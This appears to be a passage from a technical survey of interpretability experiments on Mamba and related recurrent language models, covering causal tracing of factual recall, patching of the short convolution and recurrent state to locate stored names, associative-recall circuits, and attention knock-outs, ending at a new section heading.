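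The type of word that differs between the donor and recipient prompts matters for patching. If the prompts differ in a number and a state patch 200 tokens later has no effect, the layer may never have stored the number, or it may have stored it and then lost it. Patching at a series of positions can distinguish these cases, because the effect appears and then fades if the number was stored and lost. Prompts that differ in a common first name close to the question are a much easier test.

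These figures need to be measured again for hybrid models. In trained hybrids, *What Attention Recalls and Recurrence Controls in Hybrid Language Models* (2026) kept either the attention layers' stored keys and values or the recurrent state, and discarded the other. With only the recurrent state, the models kept to the right language, persona and tone, but their accuracy at retrieving an exact value from the context fell to zero. Recurrent models without attention can do at least part of such tasks. Recurrent layers trained alongside attention layers apparently don't learn exact retrieval because the attention layers handle it. A state patch that transfers a name in Mamba may therefore transfer only the style of the reply in a hybrid.

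## Tracing where Mamba recalls a fact

To complete "The Space Needle is in downtown", a model has to recall which city the building is in. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) used causal tracing to find where a transformer does this. Two years later, Sharma and colleagues ran a similar experiment on Mamba-2.8b.

### The early and late sites in GPT-2 XL

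Meng and colleagues took 1,000 prompts that GPT-2 XL, a transformer with 48 layers, completes correctly. They corrupted each prompt by adding random noise to the embeddings of the subject's tokens, which cut the average probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points, to about 8.5 per cent. They then restored internal values to their clean versions and measured how much of the lost probability this recovered.

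Restoring the residual stream worked in two places. The first, which Meng and colleagues call the early site, is the last token of the subject in the middle layers, where the best layer recovered 8.7 points, nearly half the loss. The second, the late site, is the last token of the prompt in the top layers. An effect there is expected because the model computes its prediction from that vector.

Meng and colleagues then restored the outputs of the feed-forward layers (MLPs) and the attention layers separately. At the early site, the MLPs recovered up to 6.6 points and attention only 1.6. At the last token of the prompt, attention mattered more, peaking at about 8 points around layer 32. They concluded that the MLPs retrieve stored information about the subject, and that attention later copies it to the end of the prompt.

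A further experiment supported this reading. They restored the residual stream at the subject's last token but held the MLP outputs at that token at their corrupted values. Restoring a low layer then had almost no effect, while restoring a higher layer worked nearly as well as before. Holding the attention outputs at their corrupted values instead produced no such pattern. A clean vector low in the network therefore helps mainly because the MLPs above it process it.

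### Swapping the subject instead of adding noise

Sharma and colleagues used 400 facts from six relations: the city a place is in, the capital of a country, a person's occupation, an athlete's sport, a company's headquarters and the maker of a product. They corrupted a prompt by replacing its subject with another from the same relation that has a different answer, such as Pelé in place of Michael Jordan.

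They swapped subjects on the advice of Zhang and Nanda, whose *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* compared swapping with adding noise on GPT-2 XL. The peak for the MLPs was two to five times as high with noise as with swaps, and a clear peak near layer 16 almost vanished with swaps. Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise produces activations unlike any that occurred in training. In a task where a smaller GPT-2 model must choose between two names, certain attention heads normally give the right name an average attention weight of 0.58. After a swap, these heads favored the other name in the same way, but after noise they gave the two names almost equal weights of 0.26 and 0.21.

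Another reason to avoid noise in Mamba is that it would also change how much of its state each layer discards at the subject, possibly by amounts that no real word would cause.

Swapping Jordan and Pelé can't show where Mamba recognizes that its subject is an athlete, because both men are athletes. We also can't compare effect sizes in Mamba with those in GPT-2 XL, because the two experiments use different corruptions and scores.

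Sharma and colleagues restored the residual stream one layer and one token at a time. For the block output $o$, the output gate $g$ and the read $y$, they restored ten neighboring layers at once. Meng and colleagues had done the same with MLPs and attention, after finding that restoring a single layer generally had a negligible effect.

### Both sites reappear, but no component acts only at the early one

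In Mamba-2.8b, restoring the residual stream had strong effects at the same two sites, the subject's last token in the early and middle layers and the prompt's last token in the late layers. The effects were split differently among the model's components. For comparison, Sharma and colleagues traced the same facts in Pythia-2.8b, a transformer of similar size.

| Restored component | Subject's last token, early to middle layers | Prompt's last token, late layers |
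|---|---|---|
| Mamba-2.8b, block output $o$ | Strong | Strong |
| Mamba-2.8b, read $y$ | Little or none | Strong |
| Mamba-2.8b, output gate $g$ | Very weak | Weaker still |
| Pythia-2.8b, MLP output | Strong | Little or none |
| GPT-2 XL, attention output (Meng and colleagues) | Weak | Strong |

The read behaves like attention in GPT-2 XL. No component of Mamba behaves like Pythia's MLPs, which act at the early site but not the late one. The output gate comes closest, but its effect is weak.

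A partial explanation is that the block multiplies the read by the gate. Suppose that in one channel the clean run has a read of 2 and a gate of 3, and the corrupted run has a read of −1 and a gate of 1. The products are 6 and −1. Restoring only the gate gives −3, which is further from the clean value than the corrupted product was. Restoring only the read gives 2, and restoring both gives 6. A gate can therefore be essential and still show little or no effect when we restore it alone.

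To isolate the contribution of the output projection matrix $W_o$, Sharma and colleagues subtracted the indirect effects of the read and the gate from that of the block output. A clear effect remained at the early site, and they took it as confirmation that $W_o$ has a mediating role there. But $W_o$ is the same in both runs, and restoring the read and the gate together restores the block output exactly. In the example, the separate changes are −2 for the gate and +3 for the read, which add up to 1, while the joint change is 7. The remaining 6 comes from multiplying the read by the gate. The subtraction therefore shows that the read and the gate interact at the early site, but it gives no separate evidence about $W_o$. The matrix may still be a good place to edit a fact, since the product has to pass through it.

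Pythia is also only one transformer, and others rely on attention and MLPs differently. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (Choe, Cho and colleagues, 2025) traced 17 models, using noise and 100 facts. GPT and LLaMA models followed the pattern that Meng and colleagues had found. In models based on Qwen, attention in the earliest layers mattered more than the MLPs at the subject's last token. So Mamba differs from Pythia in this respect, but some models that are not recurrent also lack the GPT pattern.

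### Severed paths and the switch near layer 46

Sharma and colleagues also adapted the severed-path experiment. They restored the residual stream at one layer and one token while keeping that token's reads, gates or block outputs at their corrupted values.

At the subject's last token, each of the three holds greatly weakened restorations made below about layer 27 or 28. Holding the block outputs weakened them most, followed by the gates and then the reads. The block outputs would be expected to come first, since holding them also blocks the effects of the reads and the gates. The gates' second place is more informative, because they had little effect alone. It fits the multiplication, since starting from the clean product of 6, returning the gate to its corrupted value gives 2 and returning the read gives −3.

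From about layer 28 of 64, the effect of restorations at the subject's last token no longer depended much on further processing at that token. By that depth, the residual stream apparently contains most of the information about the subject that is used to recall the fact. In the severed runs, clean information can still reach later tokens through the state, because a token's write to the state does not pass through its read, its gate or its block output.

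In a related test, Sharma and colleagues measured how easily the answer can be extracted from the residual stream at the subject's last token. For each factual relation, they used five examples to construct a single linear map (plus a constant) from that vector to the answer. The results were similar in the two models. The map gave the right answer more than half the time for 10 of 26 relations in Mamba and 11 in Pythia, and it did poorly in both when a relation had many possible answers.

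At the last token of the prompt, restoring the residual stream at any layer up to 46 did almost nothing, but just above layer 46 the indirect effect jumped to 1. Restoring it at the bottom of the network cannot have an effect, because both prompts end in "played" and so have the same embedding at that token. The two runs start to differ at this position only as blocks bring in information about the subject. The jump suggests that the decisive part of that information arrives within a few layers.

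Sharma and colleagues found this division between lower and upper layers sharper in Mamba than in Pythia. It is also their most precise localization, because they restored one layer at a time. Some of the sharpness may come from scoring in probability rather than in logits.

Holding the reads at the prompt's last token also weakened restorations in layers 47 to 50. All the earlier tokens come from the Pelé prompt whether or not one holds the reads, so the same state reaches the last token in both cases. Only the last token's own write, decay factors and read direction can differ. The hold therefore tests how the restored vector passes through the blocks at its own position, and the experiment can't show that these layers fetch the subject from the state.

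There is better evidence that the late layers fetch the subject. Pasting clean reads from the Jordan prompt into the late site brings back "basketball". In a separate experiment, blocking the information passed on from the subject's tokens around layers 43 to 48 lowered the probability of the answer.

### Reads from the state, but not the state itself

Sharma and colleagues traced the residual stream, the block output, the gate and the read, each at a single token. They did not copy the recurrent state from one run to another. Replacing the read comes closest to doing so, but it leaves the state unchanged.

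The finding that the state-space component matters only at the late site is therefore about retrieval. A layer may have stored all the relevant information about Jordan in its state by the end of his name without reading any of it out at that token. Restoring what the layer reads out there would then have no effect, while restoring its state could have a large one. The traces also don't show which layers' states carry the information from the subject to the end of the prompt, or whether that information is the name, the sport or something in between.

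In short prompts, they don't even show that the state has to hold the information for long. If each word of "Michael Jordan professionally played" is one token, "played" comes two positions after "Jordan", within reach of the short convolution. The read at "played" could get its information from the convolution at that token rather than from anything the state stored earlier.

Restoring the residual stream at the subject's last token, by contrast, changes too much. It affects both the computation at that token in every later block and what each of those blocks writes to the state there. The early site could reflect either effect or both. Separating them would require patching the write or the state without patching the residual stream.

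### How precisely a ten-layer window can locate anything

Restoring ten layers at once lowers the map's resolution. If a single layer were responsible for the whole effect, ten neighboring windows would contain it, and the plot would show a band ten layers wide. Ten layers are 16 per cent of Mamba-2.8b's 64 layers but 31 per cent of Pythia-2.8b's 32, so the two models' maps also differ in resolution.

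Restoring a window of layers can inflate a peak as well as widen it. Zhang and Nanda restored MLPs in GPT-2 XL in windows of 3, 5 and 10 layers and compared the results with the sum of the single-layer effects. The peaks from the windows were 1.40, 1.75 and 1.59 times as high as those from the sums. Zhang and Nanda suggest that several layers may together perform a step that none performs alone, and that restoring all of them also keeps corrupted information from entering between them.

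A study of masked diffusion language models shows how misleading tracing with windows of layers can be. These models fill in hidden tokens anywhere in a text and, unlike Mamba and GPT, can use the words on both sides. In *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models*, Guo, Mao and Guo (2026) traced one of them, LLaDA-8B, with ten-layer windows and found two peaks at the subject, in layers 0 to 8 and layers 18 to 25. When they tested single layers, only the attention in layer 0 had a large effect, about 0.23, and no MLP exceeded roughly 0.03. They concluded that the second peak was the sum of many small, redundant contributions. The first peak held up, but only as a group effect, with an indirect effect of 0.936 when they restored layers 0 to 8 together.

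For Mamba, the windowed maps support the claim that block outputs across some stretch of early and middle layers are jointly responsible for the recall, but they don't isolate a single block. The early site in the residual stream doesn't depend on windows, but a high score there may only reflect computation that lower blocks have already done.

Averages over many facts can hide differences too. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026), a paper about a tool for exploring such traces in transformers, describes tracing the Eiffel Tower's location with three wordings. The traces pointed to layers 16, 12 and 20.

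### Does reading from left to right explain the early site?

Sharma and colleagues suggest that the early site results from reading left to right, whatever the model's architecture. The end of the subject is the first point where such a model can identify the subject, and information about the subject is already useful there. They expect future left-to-right models to recall facts at that point too.

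The experiment itself may produce the early site. The two prompts differ only in the subject, and the subject's last token is the first position at which a left-to-right model has seen the whole difference. An effect there might reflect which tokens the experimenters changed more than it reflects recall. Meng and colleagues checked this in GPT-2 XL by also corrupting the token after the subject. The effects became somewhat smaller but stayed concentrated at the subject's last token. Nobody seems to have repeated the check in Mamba.

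Individual facts in GPT-2 XL fit the idea that a model recalls a fact as soon as it recognizes the subject better than the rule that recall happens at the subject's last token. For "Windows Media Player", the decisive token was "Windows", which is enough to identify the maker. For "Mitsubishi Electric", recalling the headquarters did not depend on "Electric". Sharma and colleagues similarly note that, for Mamba, "Eiffel" is more informative than "Tower".

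Models that read in both directions provide a stronger test, because the end of the subject is no special moment for them. Park and Jo (2026), in *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, traced two such models and compared each with a left-to-right transformer of similar size. They found the early site in all four, in the MLPs at the subject's last token. It was weaker in the diffusion models, even among facts that both models of a pair predicted with similar confidence:

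| Diffusion model | Left-to-right counterpart | Height of its early peak relative to the counterpart's |
|---|---|---|
| LLaDA-8B | LLaMA-3-8B | 18 to 57% |
| Dream-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | 41 to 72% |

Dream could have inherited its early site from Qwen, whose weights its developers started from, but LLaDA could not have inherited one because its developers trained it from scratch. *How Do Multilingual Language Models Remember Facts?* (2024) reports a similar early site in mT5, whose encoder also reads in both directions. This site runs through all the encoder's layers, and the subject's first token matters almost as much as its last.

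An early site can therefore appear at the end of the subject without left-to-right reading. Reading in that order may well make the site sharper, but the paired models also differ in their training, which could explain the sharper site too.

Guo and colleagues found a more fundamental difference in what the models look up. In LLaDA, the first attention layer brings the wording of the question into the subject's position before the MLPs retrieve the fact. When Guo and colleagues let the subject's tokens attend only to the words expressing the relation, that layer kept 84 per cent of its effect. When they hid the subject and left the answer visible, the recall site moved to the answer. A left-to-right model cannot bring the relation into the subject's position if the relation comes after the subject, as in "Michael Jordan professionally played". It has to gather information about Jordan before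 it reads what is being asked. Putting the relation first, as in "The sport played by Michael Jordan is", would test whether reading order shapes recall in Mamba. If it does, the subject's last token should already carry information specific to sport.

### Replications on other recurrent models

As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published a causal trace of learned facts in Mamba-2, RWKV-7 or a hybrid model. The account of the early site in recurrent models is therefore based on one study of one model.

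Endy, Grosbard and colleagues (2025) came closest to a replication in *Mamba Knockout for Unraveling Factual Information Flow*. They blocked the path from the subject to the last token in Mamba, Mamba-2 and Falcon Mamba, using 672 facts that all their models completed correctly. Blocking it in the layers somewhat past the middle lowered the probability of the right answer in every model, as in GPT-2. This supports the late half of the account and extends it to Mamba-2, but it does not test for an early site.

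Other studies of recurrent models address different questions. *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?* (2024) applied three other methods to recurrent models such as Mamba and RWKV, including steering, which adds a vector to the activations to change the model's behavior. *Beyond State Capacity* (2026) used patching in both directions on Mamba, and *The Key Handoff* (2026) swapped recurrent states in hybrids such as Nemotron-H, but both studied how models retrieve information from the prompt, which could work quite differently from recalling facts learned in training.

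Tracing these other models could also show why Mamba has no component that acts only at the early site. One possible reason is that Mamba has no separate feed-forward layers, so the same block must both process a token and move information between tokens. If so, the feed-forward layers in RWKV-7 and most hybrids should act mainly at the early site, as they do in Pythia, and Mamba-2, which also lacks these layers, should show the same pattern as Mamba.

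## Patching the short convolution and the state to find where a name is stored

A model that recalls a learned fact gets the answer from its weights. If the answer is a name from ten tokens earlier in the prompt, a recurrent model has to carry the name forward in its state. Finding where the model stores the name requires patching the state and the parts of the block that feed it. Sharma and colleagues did not do this, but Ensign and Garriga-Alonso did, in mamba-370m. They started with whole layers and worked down to single terms of one layer's convolution. The same sequence of experiments should work on other recurrent models.

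### A prompt with three names

The task was indirect object identification, which researchers first studied in the transformer GPT-2 Small. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) summarizes the original version, in which the prompt mentions Mary and John, says that John gave someone a bottle of milk, and stops before naming the recipient. The correct continuation is "Mary". GPT-2 Small appears to find the two names, detect which one is repeated, and predict the other.

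Ensign and Garriga-Alonso used three names because they found that using two made the task too simple and the results misleading. A typical prompt would be "Friends Anna, Ben and Clara went to the office. Clara and Anna gave a necklace to", where the answer is "Ben", the only friend mentioned just once. The model gets about 96 per cent of such prompts right and is the smallest Mamba model that does well on them.

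Ensign and Garriga-Alonso corrupted the prompts in five ways. Three replace the answer's name with a new one in the first, second or third place of the list, which changes the answer too, for example from Ben to Dan. The other two change a name in the second sentence. For example, changing "Clara and Anna" to "Clara and Ben" makes the answer "Anna". Replacing the answer's name tests where the model stores the identity of the answer, while changing the second sentence tests where it records which names have already appeared twice. They reported each corruption separately because an average over patches at different tokens would mean little.

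### From 48 layers to one

They first patched the input of one layer at one token, with the corrupted prompt as the donor run, and repeated this for every layer and token. The effects, averaged over 80 prompts, were largest at layers 0 and 39. (The numbering starts at 0, so the last layer is 47.)

Next they removed layers by setting their output to zero. A removed layer has no corrupted answer to compare with, so they measured the right name's share of the probability among the four names in the clean and corrupted prompts, which is 83 per cent in the intact model. Layers 0 and 39 again proved essential. Most layers matter far less. By repeatedly removing the layer whose loss did the least harm, they could delete about half of the network with little loss of accuracy. The same was true of GPT-2 Small.

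Neither experiment shows whether each of the two layers processes tokens separately or moves information from one token to another. To test this, Ensign and Garriga-Alonso replaced a layer's convolution inputs at every position with those from the corrupted prompt. The layer's convolution and state then contain only information from the corrupted prompt, so the layer can't carry anything specific to the clean prompt from one token to later ones. It can still receive such information from the layers below.

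They started with all 48 layers in this condition and restored the one that raised accuracy the most. They then kept restoring the next most helpful layer until accuracy reached about 90 per cent. They did this for each combination of sentence template and corruption. Layer 39 was always restored first, with a large effect, and layers 39 and 15 were in every final set. Layer 0 was missing from 82 per cent of the sets.

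Layer 0 is therefore essential, but mostly for how it processes each token at its own position. Researchers suspect that the first layer of a transformer helps combine the pieces of words that are split into several tokens. Mamba-370m may also be able to do this, but the task did not require it because all the names were single tokens.

The search has two weaknesses. Like any patching experiment, it misses what the two prompts have in common, such as the fact that two people are giving a present. It is also greedy, so it finds a small set of layers, but not necessarily the smallest. If two layers could each do the same job, the search would restore one and might never restore the other. Layer 39 came first every time, which is much stronger evidence than the absence of any particular layer. Layer 15's contribution is still unknown.

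Mohan, Gupta and colleagues (2026) use the term "bottleneck" more loosely in *Interpreting and Steering State-Space Models via Activation Subspace Bottlenecks*. They describe one at layer 20 of Mamba-130M, where they selected 668 of 768 activation subspaces. Multiplying selected activations by a constant, at that layer and at similar layers of other models, improved performance on six benchmarks by an average of 8.27 per cent across seven models.

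### The name enters the state one token late

In layer 39, Ensign and Garriga-Alonso used cosine similarity, which measures whether two vectors point the same way, to compare each token's write with the state at every position. The writes that stayed visible in the state came one token after each name, so in the example the write at "and" would persist rather than the one at "Ben". They used this pattern only as a lead, since similarity doesn't establish a cause.

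A lower layer might already have moved the name to the next token, or layer 39's own convolution might do it. The convolution makes it possible to tell these apart, because it is a sum of four terms. Before the SiLU function, and leaving aside a constant, its value at token $t$ in each channel is

$$w_0 a_t + w_{-1}a_{t-1} + w_{-2}a_{t-2} + w_{-3}a_{t-3}.$$

Suppose the name is at token $n$. If a lower layer has moved it, then $a_{n+1}$ already contains the name, and corrupting the term $w_0 a_{n+1}$ should hurt. If layer 39 moves it, the name is still in $a_n$, which reaches token $n+1$ through the term $w_{-1}a_n$. They patched the terms one at a time, and the effect was in $w_{-1}a_n$. Layer 39's convolution does the shifting. (The fourth term has no effect, since its weights are always zero in this model.)

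This explains why the effect of their state patches began one token after the altered name.

Patching layer 39's block output showed where the information leaves the layer. Only the output at the last token mattered. Layer 39 therefore stores the names as they arrive but contributes to the answer only at the last token, where the model produces it.

### Checking the output with single connections

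A patch to a block's output changes the input of every block above it. Ensign and Garriga-Alonso also tested the connections between pairs of layers. Because the residual stream is a sum, one can corrupt what layer $j$ receives from layer $i$ and leave everything else alone:

$$\text{input}_j \;\rightarrow\; \text{input}_j - o_i + o_i^{\text{corrupted}} .$$

With 48 layers there are 1,128 pairs of an earlier layer $i$ and a later layer $j$, and at 20 token positions there are over 22,000 connections, too many to test one by one. Edge attribution patching estimates the effects of all of them at once. It multiplies the change in layer $i$'s output by the gradient of the score with respect to layer $j$'s input, which measures how much a small change in that input would move the score. One can then rank the connections and keep the fewest with which the model still solves the task.

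Layer 39 is central to the connections that survived. Nearly every layer below it sends it information at the positions of the names. At the last token, layer 39 sends its output to layers 43, 45, 46 and 47 and directly to the final prediction. Some connections from layer 39 at earlier tokens also survived, which seems to contradict the results of the output patches. But removing them all lowered accuracy only from 85.2 to 83.8 per cent and the normalized logit difference from 0.877 to 0.873, so either they hardly matter or the model compensates for their loss.

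Several methods give consistent results, so the case for layer 39 is strong. However, the results cover only one model, one task and four closely related sentence templates. A different task might depend on another layer.

### Overwriting one name with another

If layer 39 stores a name in a simple form, it should be possible to replace it without running a matching donor prompt. Ensign and Garriga-Alonso collected the convolution output $x$ at the token after each name, over many prompts. For each name and each of the five places where a name can occur, they averaged 50 to 100 of these vectors. They then tried two ways of turning Ben into Dan. One was to overwrite $x_{n+1}$ with Dan's average. The other was to subtract Ben's average and add Dan's:

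$$x_{n+1} \;\rightarrow\; x_{n+1} - \mu_{\text{Ben}} + \mu_{\text{Dan}} .$$

Overwriting worked adequately. Subtracting and adding made the model prefer the desired name more than 95 per cent of the time, probably because this method preserves whatever else the vector contains about that sentence.

The same difference vector works across sentences, which suggests that names are represented linearly, meaning that changing the name adds roughly the same vector in every context. This result applies to the convolution output $x$ and doesn't carry over directly to the state, because the step size and the write direction also depend on $x$, so the write is not linear in $x$. Averages would miss a name that a model stores non-linearly.

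The edit also confirms the one-token shift. It changed nothing at the name's own position, so if layer 39 had also taken the name from there, the old name should have survived and the edit should have failed more often.

Because they kept a separate average for each place in the sentence, they could also insert an average from one place into another, for example John's average from the third name in the list into the first. The first three places were interchangeable. The fourth and fifth, where names appear for the second time, were much less compatible. Separating first mentions from second mentions is useful for the task, since the answer is the name mentioned only once. The first three places may be interchangeable because the model doesn't record the order of the list, or because later computation corrects a wrong position. The experiment can't distinguish these two explanations.

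A layer below 39 has probably already marked the second mention of a name as a repeat, which requires moving information between tokens. Layer 15 is an obvious candidate, though nobody has tested it for this. Layer 39's convolution might detect some repeats from the full stop between the sentences, but for the fifth name the full stop is out of its range. At the token after that name, the filter covers only "gave", the name and the "and" before it. After the third name, it covers "went", the name and "and". The different verb probably doesn't mark the repeat, because the first three names are also followed by different tokens (",", "and" and "went", in that order) and their averages are still interchangeable.

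### The same delay in a smaller Mamba model

In *Towards Universality*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2024) independently found the delay in mamba-130m, which has 24 layers, and called it the "off-by-one motif". Their main task was induction, in which the model should predict token B after token A if B followed A earlier in the text. They used path patching, which lets a patched value influence the output only along chosen paths while everything else stays as in the clean run. Here they blocked the paths through the states of other layers.

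They corrupted B and replaced the state just before the second A, one layer at a time. Replacing it in layer 17 lowered the logit of B by 8.1 to 10.2, which cuts B's odds by a factor of more than 3,000 if the other logits don't change. Layer 20 had the next largest effect, 0.7 to 2.0, and most other layers had little effect. The two As were between 8 and 128 tokens apart, and the effect was nearly as large at 128 as at 8, so whatever layer 17 uses to store B apparently hardly decays over that distance.

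They then patched the input and the output of layer 17's convolution at single tokens. The table gives the average change in the logit of B, as a range over the five distances.

| Patched in layer 17 | At A | At B | One token after B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolution input, with A corrupted | −8.3 to −11.4 | −1.5 to 0.7 | 0.0 to 0.2 |
| Convolution input, with B corrupted | 0.0 | −9.1 to −15.2 | −0.1 to 0.3 |
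| Convolution output, with B corrupted | 0.0 | 0.0 | −9.1 to −16.8 |

Before the convolution, each token's information is at its own position. After it, all the information about B is at the token that follows B. A's information must be there too, because corrupting A before the convolution does about as much damage as corrupting B, and information can enter this layer's state only through the convolution. The layer therefore writes both tokens to the state in a single step, two positions after A and one position after B.

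Wang and colleagues also saw the names enter the state one token late on the indirect-object task. Ensign and Garriga-Alonso found the same delay in a model of a different size. Both models belong to the original Mamba family, so the finding may not extend to recurrent models with a different design or training.

### Models trained only to recall pairs

Pretrained models do many things at once, which makes it hard to say what a component is for. Arora, Rathi and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Evaluation of Transformers and State Space Models*, trained small two-layer models from scratch on associative recall. Each text lists 32 key-value pairs and then repeats one key, and the model must give its value. With only four pairs, "A 2 C 3 F 9 D 1" followed by "C" should give "3". The vocabulary had 8,192 keys and values, which allowed too many combinations to memorize, and the models saw about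 100,000 texts.

They trained several architectures at widths from 16 to 256 and searched over learning rates for each. At width 256, Mamba gave the right answer an average probability of 90.3 per cent. A transformer reached 100 per cent at every width from 32 up.

To find out how the models did it, Arora and colleagues corrupted the relevant key and then restored the clean input to the second layer at one position. The position that brings the answer back indicates how far the first layer has got:

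- If restoring the value's position works, the first layer has attached the key to its value, and the second layer will look it up. This is how transformers usually solve the task.
- If restoring the final query works, the first layer has already found the answer.
- If restoring the key's position works, the first layer has done nothing important, and everything is left to the second.

Here are the average probabilities of the right answer at width 256:

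| Model | Key corrupted | Restored at key | Restored at value | Restored at query |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 4.8% | 5.3% | 100.0% | 4.3% |
| Mamba | 4.9% | 5.3% | 5.4% | 90.3% |

Mamba performs the whole task in its first layer. Tests of a one-layer Mamba confirmed this: it answered 96.25 per cent of the questions correctly, compared with 91.25 per cent for the two-layer model, while a one-layer transformer failed. Only the Mamba of width 32 performed the task in its second layer instead.

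These patches between layers can't show how one layer performs both steps, so Arora and colleagues restored the convolution's output inside the layer at single tokens. In nine of the ten trained Mamba models that performed well enough to analyze, the information about the key reappeared at the *next* key, the token after the value. In "A 2 C 3", the information the model needs about A and 2 comes together at C. This matches mamba-130m, where the write for A and B comes one token after B. In the tenth model, the key's information moved to the value, in the second layer.

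### Whether recall depends on the convolution

Arora and colleagues also varied the width of the convolution. Mamba failed with a width of 1, which covers only the current token, but its accuracy jumped with a width of 2, which also covers the previous token. Mamba also failed when they removed the convolution.

Okpekpe and Orvieto (2025), in *Revisiting associative recall in modern recurrent models*, dispute that the convolution is essential. In more than 3,000 training runs, they found that Mamba learns recall only within a narrow range of learning rates, which a search over only a few rates can miss. With careful tuning, Mamba could still learn recall without its convolution. If they are right, a model that fails without the convolution may have been trained at the wrong learning rate.

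Boesch and Wee (2026), in *Anatomy of Associative Recall in Fixed-State Recurrences*, tested both claims on one-layer models with about 29,000 parameters and 1,024 state entries. They changed one component at a time and measured recall accuracy with 32 pairs.

| Recurrent layer | Without convolution | With convolution | Without convolution, best learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gated DeltaNet | 0.518 | 0.983 | 0.870 |
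| Mamba-2 | 0.151 | 0.592 | 0.172 |

At matched learning rates, the convolution adds about 0.45 for both Gated DeltaNet and Mamba-2. Tuning shrinks the gap to about 0.13 for Gated DeltaNet, which reaches 0.999 with the convolution, but does almost nothing for Mamba-2. Boesch and Wee note that their Mamba-2 layer learns less well than the official implementation, so there is some doubt about the Mamba-2 results.

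A second layer can sometimes do the convolution's job. Arora and colleagues devised a harder task in which a random grammar generates the text and a key need not be next to its value. A two-layer Mamba without a convolution still gave the right answer a probability of 93.4 per cent on this task. Restoring the value's position brought the answer back, so the model used the same two-step method as transformers. An experimenter who finds no shift in the convolution should therefore look for a lower layer that brings the two tokens together.

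### Why a key and its value belong in the same write

The short convolution helps because of the way a recurrent layer stores things. Each write combines a content, $x_t$, with a direction, $B_t$, and a later read retrieves the contents whose directions match $C_q$. Without a convolution, content and direction both come from the same token. *On the Recall Scaling Laws in Mamba* works this out for a stripped-down layer with no output gate, no non-linear functions and a decay factor of 1. Let $e_t$ be the vector for token $t$, and suppose that different tokens have perpendicular vectors of length 1. Without the convolution, the simplest such layer reads at token $q$

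$$\sum_{t\le q} e_t\,(e_t\cdot e_q).$$

The product in brackets is 1 when token $t$ is the same as the query and 0 otherwise, so a query for C returns C, which is useless.

With a convolution of width 2, the layer has access to both $e_{t-1}$ and $e_t$ at every token. It can take the direction of the write from the previous token and the content from the current one, which changes the read to

$$\sum_{t\le q} e_t\,(e_{t-1}\cdot e_q).$$

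When the input is "A 6 C 7" followed by the query "C", the layer stores 6 under the direction A at the token 6, and 7 under the direction C at the token 7. It also stores C under the direction 6, but the query matches only the direction C, so the layer returns 7.

Perpendicular vectors would require a layer as wide as the vocabulary. Real layers use vectors that are only nearly perpendicular, so each wrong pair adds a little noise to the read. The paper proves that such a layer can answer correctly with high probability if the product of its width and the number of state entries per channel grows in proportion to the number of pairs times the logarithm of the vocabulary size. Doubling the number of pairs therefore requires about twice as much state, while doubling a large vocabulary increases the required state only slightly.

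To check whether trained models use this construction, the researchers trained the stripped-down layer and multiplied its weight matrices together to see which tokens it matches and which it returns. Queries matched the previous token of each stored pair, and the layer returned the current one, as in the formula. The trained layer had nearly perfect recall with a convolution of width 2, but recall failed completely without the convolution. A full Mamba layer showed a similar relation between size and accuracy, though the proof doesn't cover it.

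The circuit explains why the key has to move, but not why the value is also late in mamba-130m and in nine of Arora and colleagues' ten models. In the formula, the key arrives one token late and the value on time. A late value works equally well, since the key and value are still written together, but it isn't necessary. The circuit also doesn't explain why names arrive late in the indirect-object task, where the model has no list of pairs to look up. In an informal check with names of several tokens, Ensign and Garriga-Alonso saw the mark in layer 39's state right after the *first* token of the name, which suggests that the model isn't waiting until it has seen the whole name. Both they and Wang and colleagues leave the reason open.

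### Where to look for a name

When testing whether a Mamba layer stores a name, one should patch the token after the name as well as the name itself. For the key of a pair, it is worth going two tokens further. In layer 39 of mamba-370m, a name at token $n$ shows up in these places:

| Site | Where patching has an effect |
|---|---|
| Convolution input $a$ | Token $n$ |
| Convolution output $x$ | Token $n+1$ |
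| Recurrent state $h$ | Token $n+1$ to the last token |
| Block output $o$ | The last token only |

Someone who patched only $x_n$ and $h_n$ would conclude that this layer doesn't store the name. The delay also affects knock-outs, because the next token can still pass the name on when the name's own write is blocked.

The rule depends on the architecture. Lahoti, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Mamba-3*, replaced the short convolution with a change to the recurrence itself:

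$$h_t = \alpha_t\big(h_{t-1} + (1-\lambda_t)\Delta_t u_{t-1}\big) + \lambda_t\Delta_t u_t .$$

Here $u_t$ is the product $B_tx_t$, $\alpha_t$ is the decay factor, and $\lambda_t$ is a number between 0 and 1 that depends on the input. If $\lambda_t$ is always 1, this is the Mamba-2 update. Otherwise each token enters the state in two parts, one at its own position and one at the next. A state patch at the name would then transfer only the first part, and the recipient run would add its own second part. To avoid this, the patch has to replace the stored product $u_t$ along with the state, just as a patch in Mamba replaces the convolution buffer.

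The term in $u_{t-1}$ resembles the old shift, but it multiplies the previous token's content by that token's own direction, so no single write combines a key with the value after it. By this formula, a Mamba-3 model would need a lower layer to bring the key to the value's position first, as a transformer does. A search for the name in Mamba-3 should therefore include the layers below the one that stores it.

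## Blocking the path from one token to another

Patching shows where a model holds a piece of information. Researchers use another test, called a knock-out, to find out whether the last token of a prompt gets that information directly from the token that supplied it. They block the path between the two tokens and measure how far the answer's probability falls. In a transformer, they can do this by changing one number per attention head. Mamba has no such number, and the two groups that have tried knock-outs on it disagree about whether it is possible to block a single path.

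### The transformer version

Geva, Bastings and colleagues developed the method in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (2023) to study how transformers recall facts. They set the attention score between two tokens to minus infinity in every head of nine neighboring layers at once in GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers, and five in GPT-J, which has 28. For each model, they used about 1,200 facts that it completed correctly.

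Cutting the last token off from the subject in the middle and upper layers lowered the probability of the answer by up to 60 per cent. Cutting it off in lower layers from the other words, which express the relation, lowered the probability by 35 to 45 per cent. Geva and colleagues concluded that the last token first receives information about the relation and then extracts the answer from the subject.

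Cutting a path to the last token doesn't change any earlier token, because no earlier token depends on the last one. The effect therefore comes only from the missing connection and the redistributed attention weight.

Geva and colleagues block several layers together because the information may already have crossed in a layer below the cut. They also found that cutting off the first token of the prompt does damage no matter what that token is. When they left the first token connected, the largest effect for the subject shrank from 60 to 40 per cent.

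### Subtracting one token's contribution

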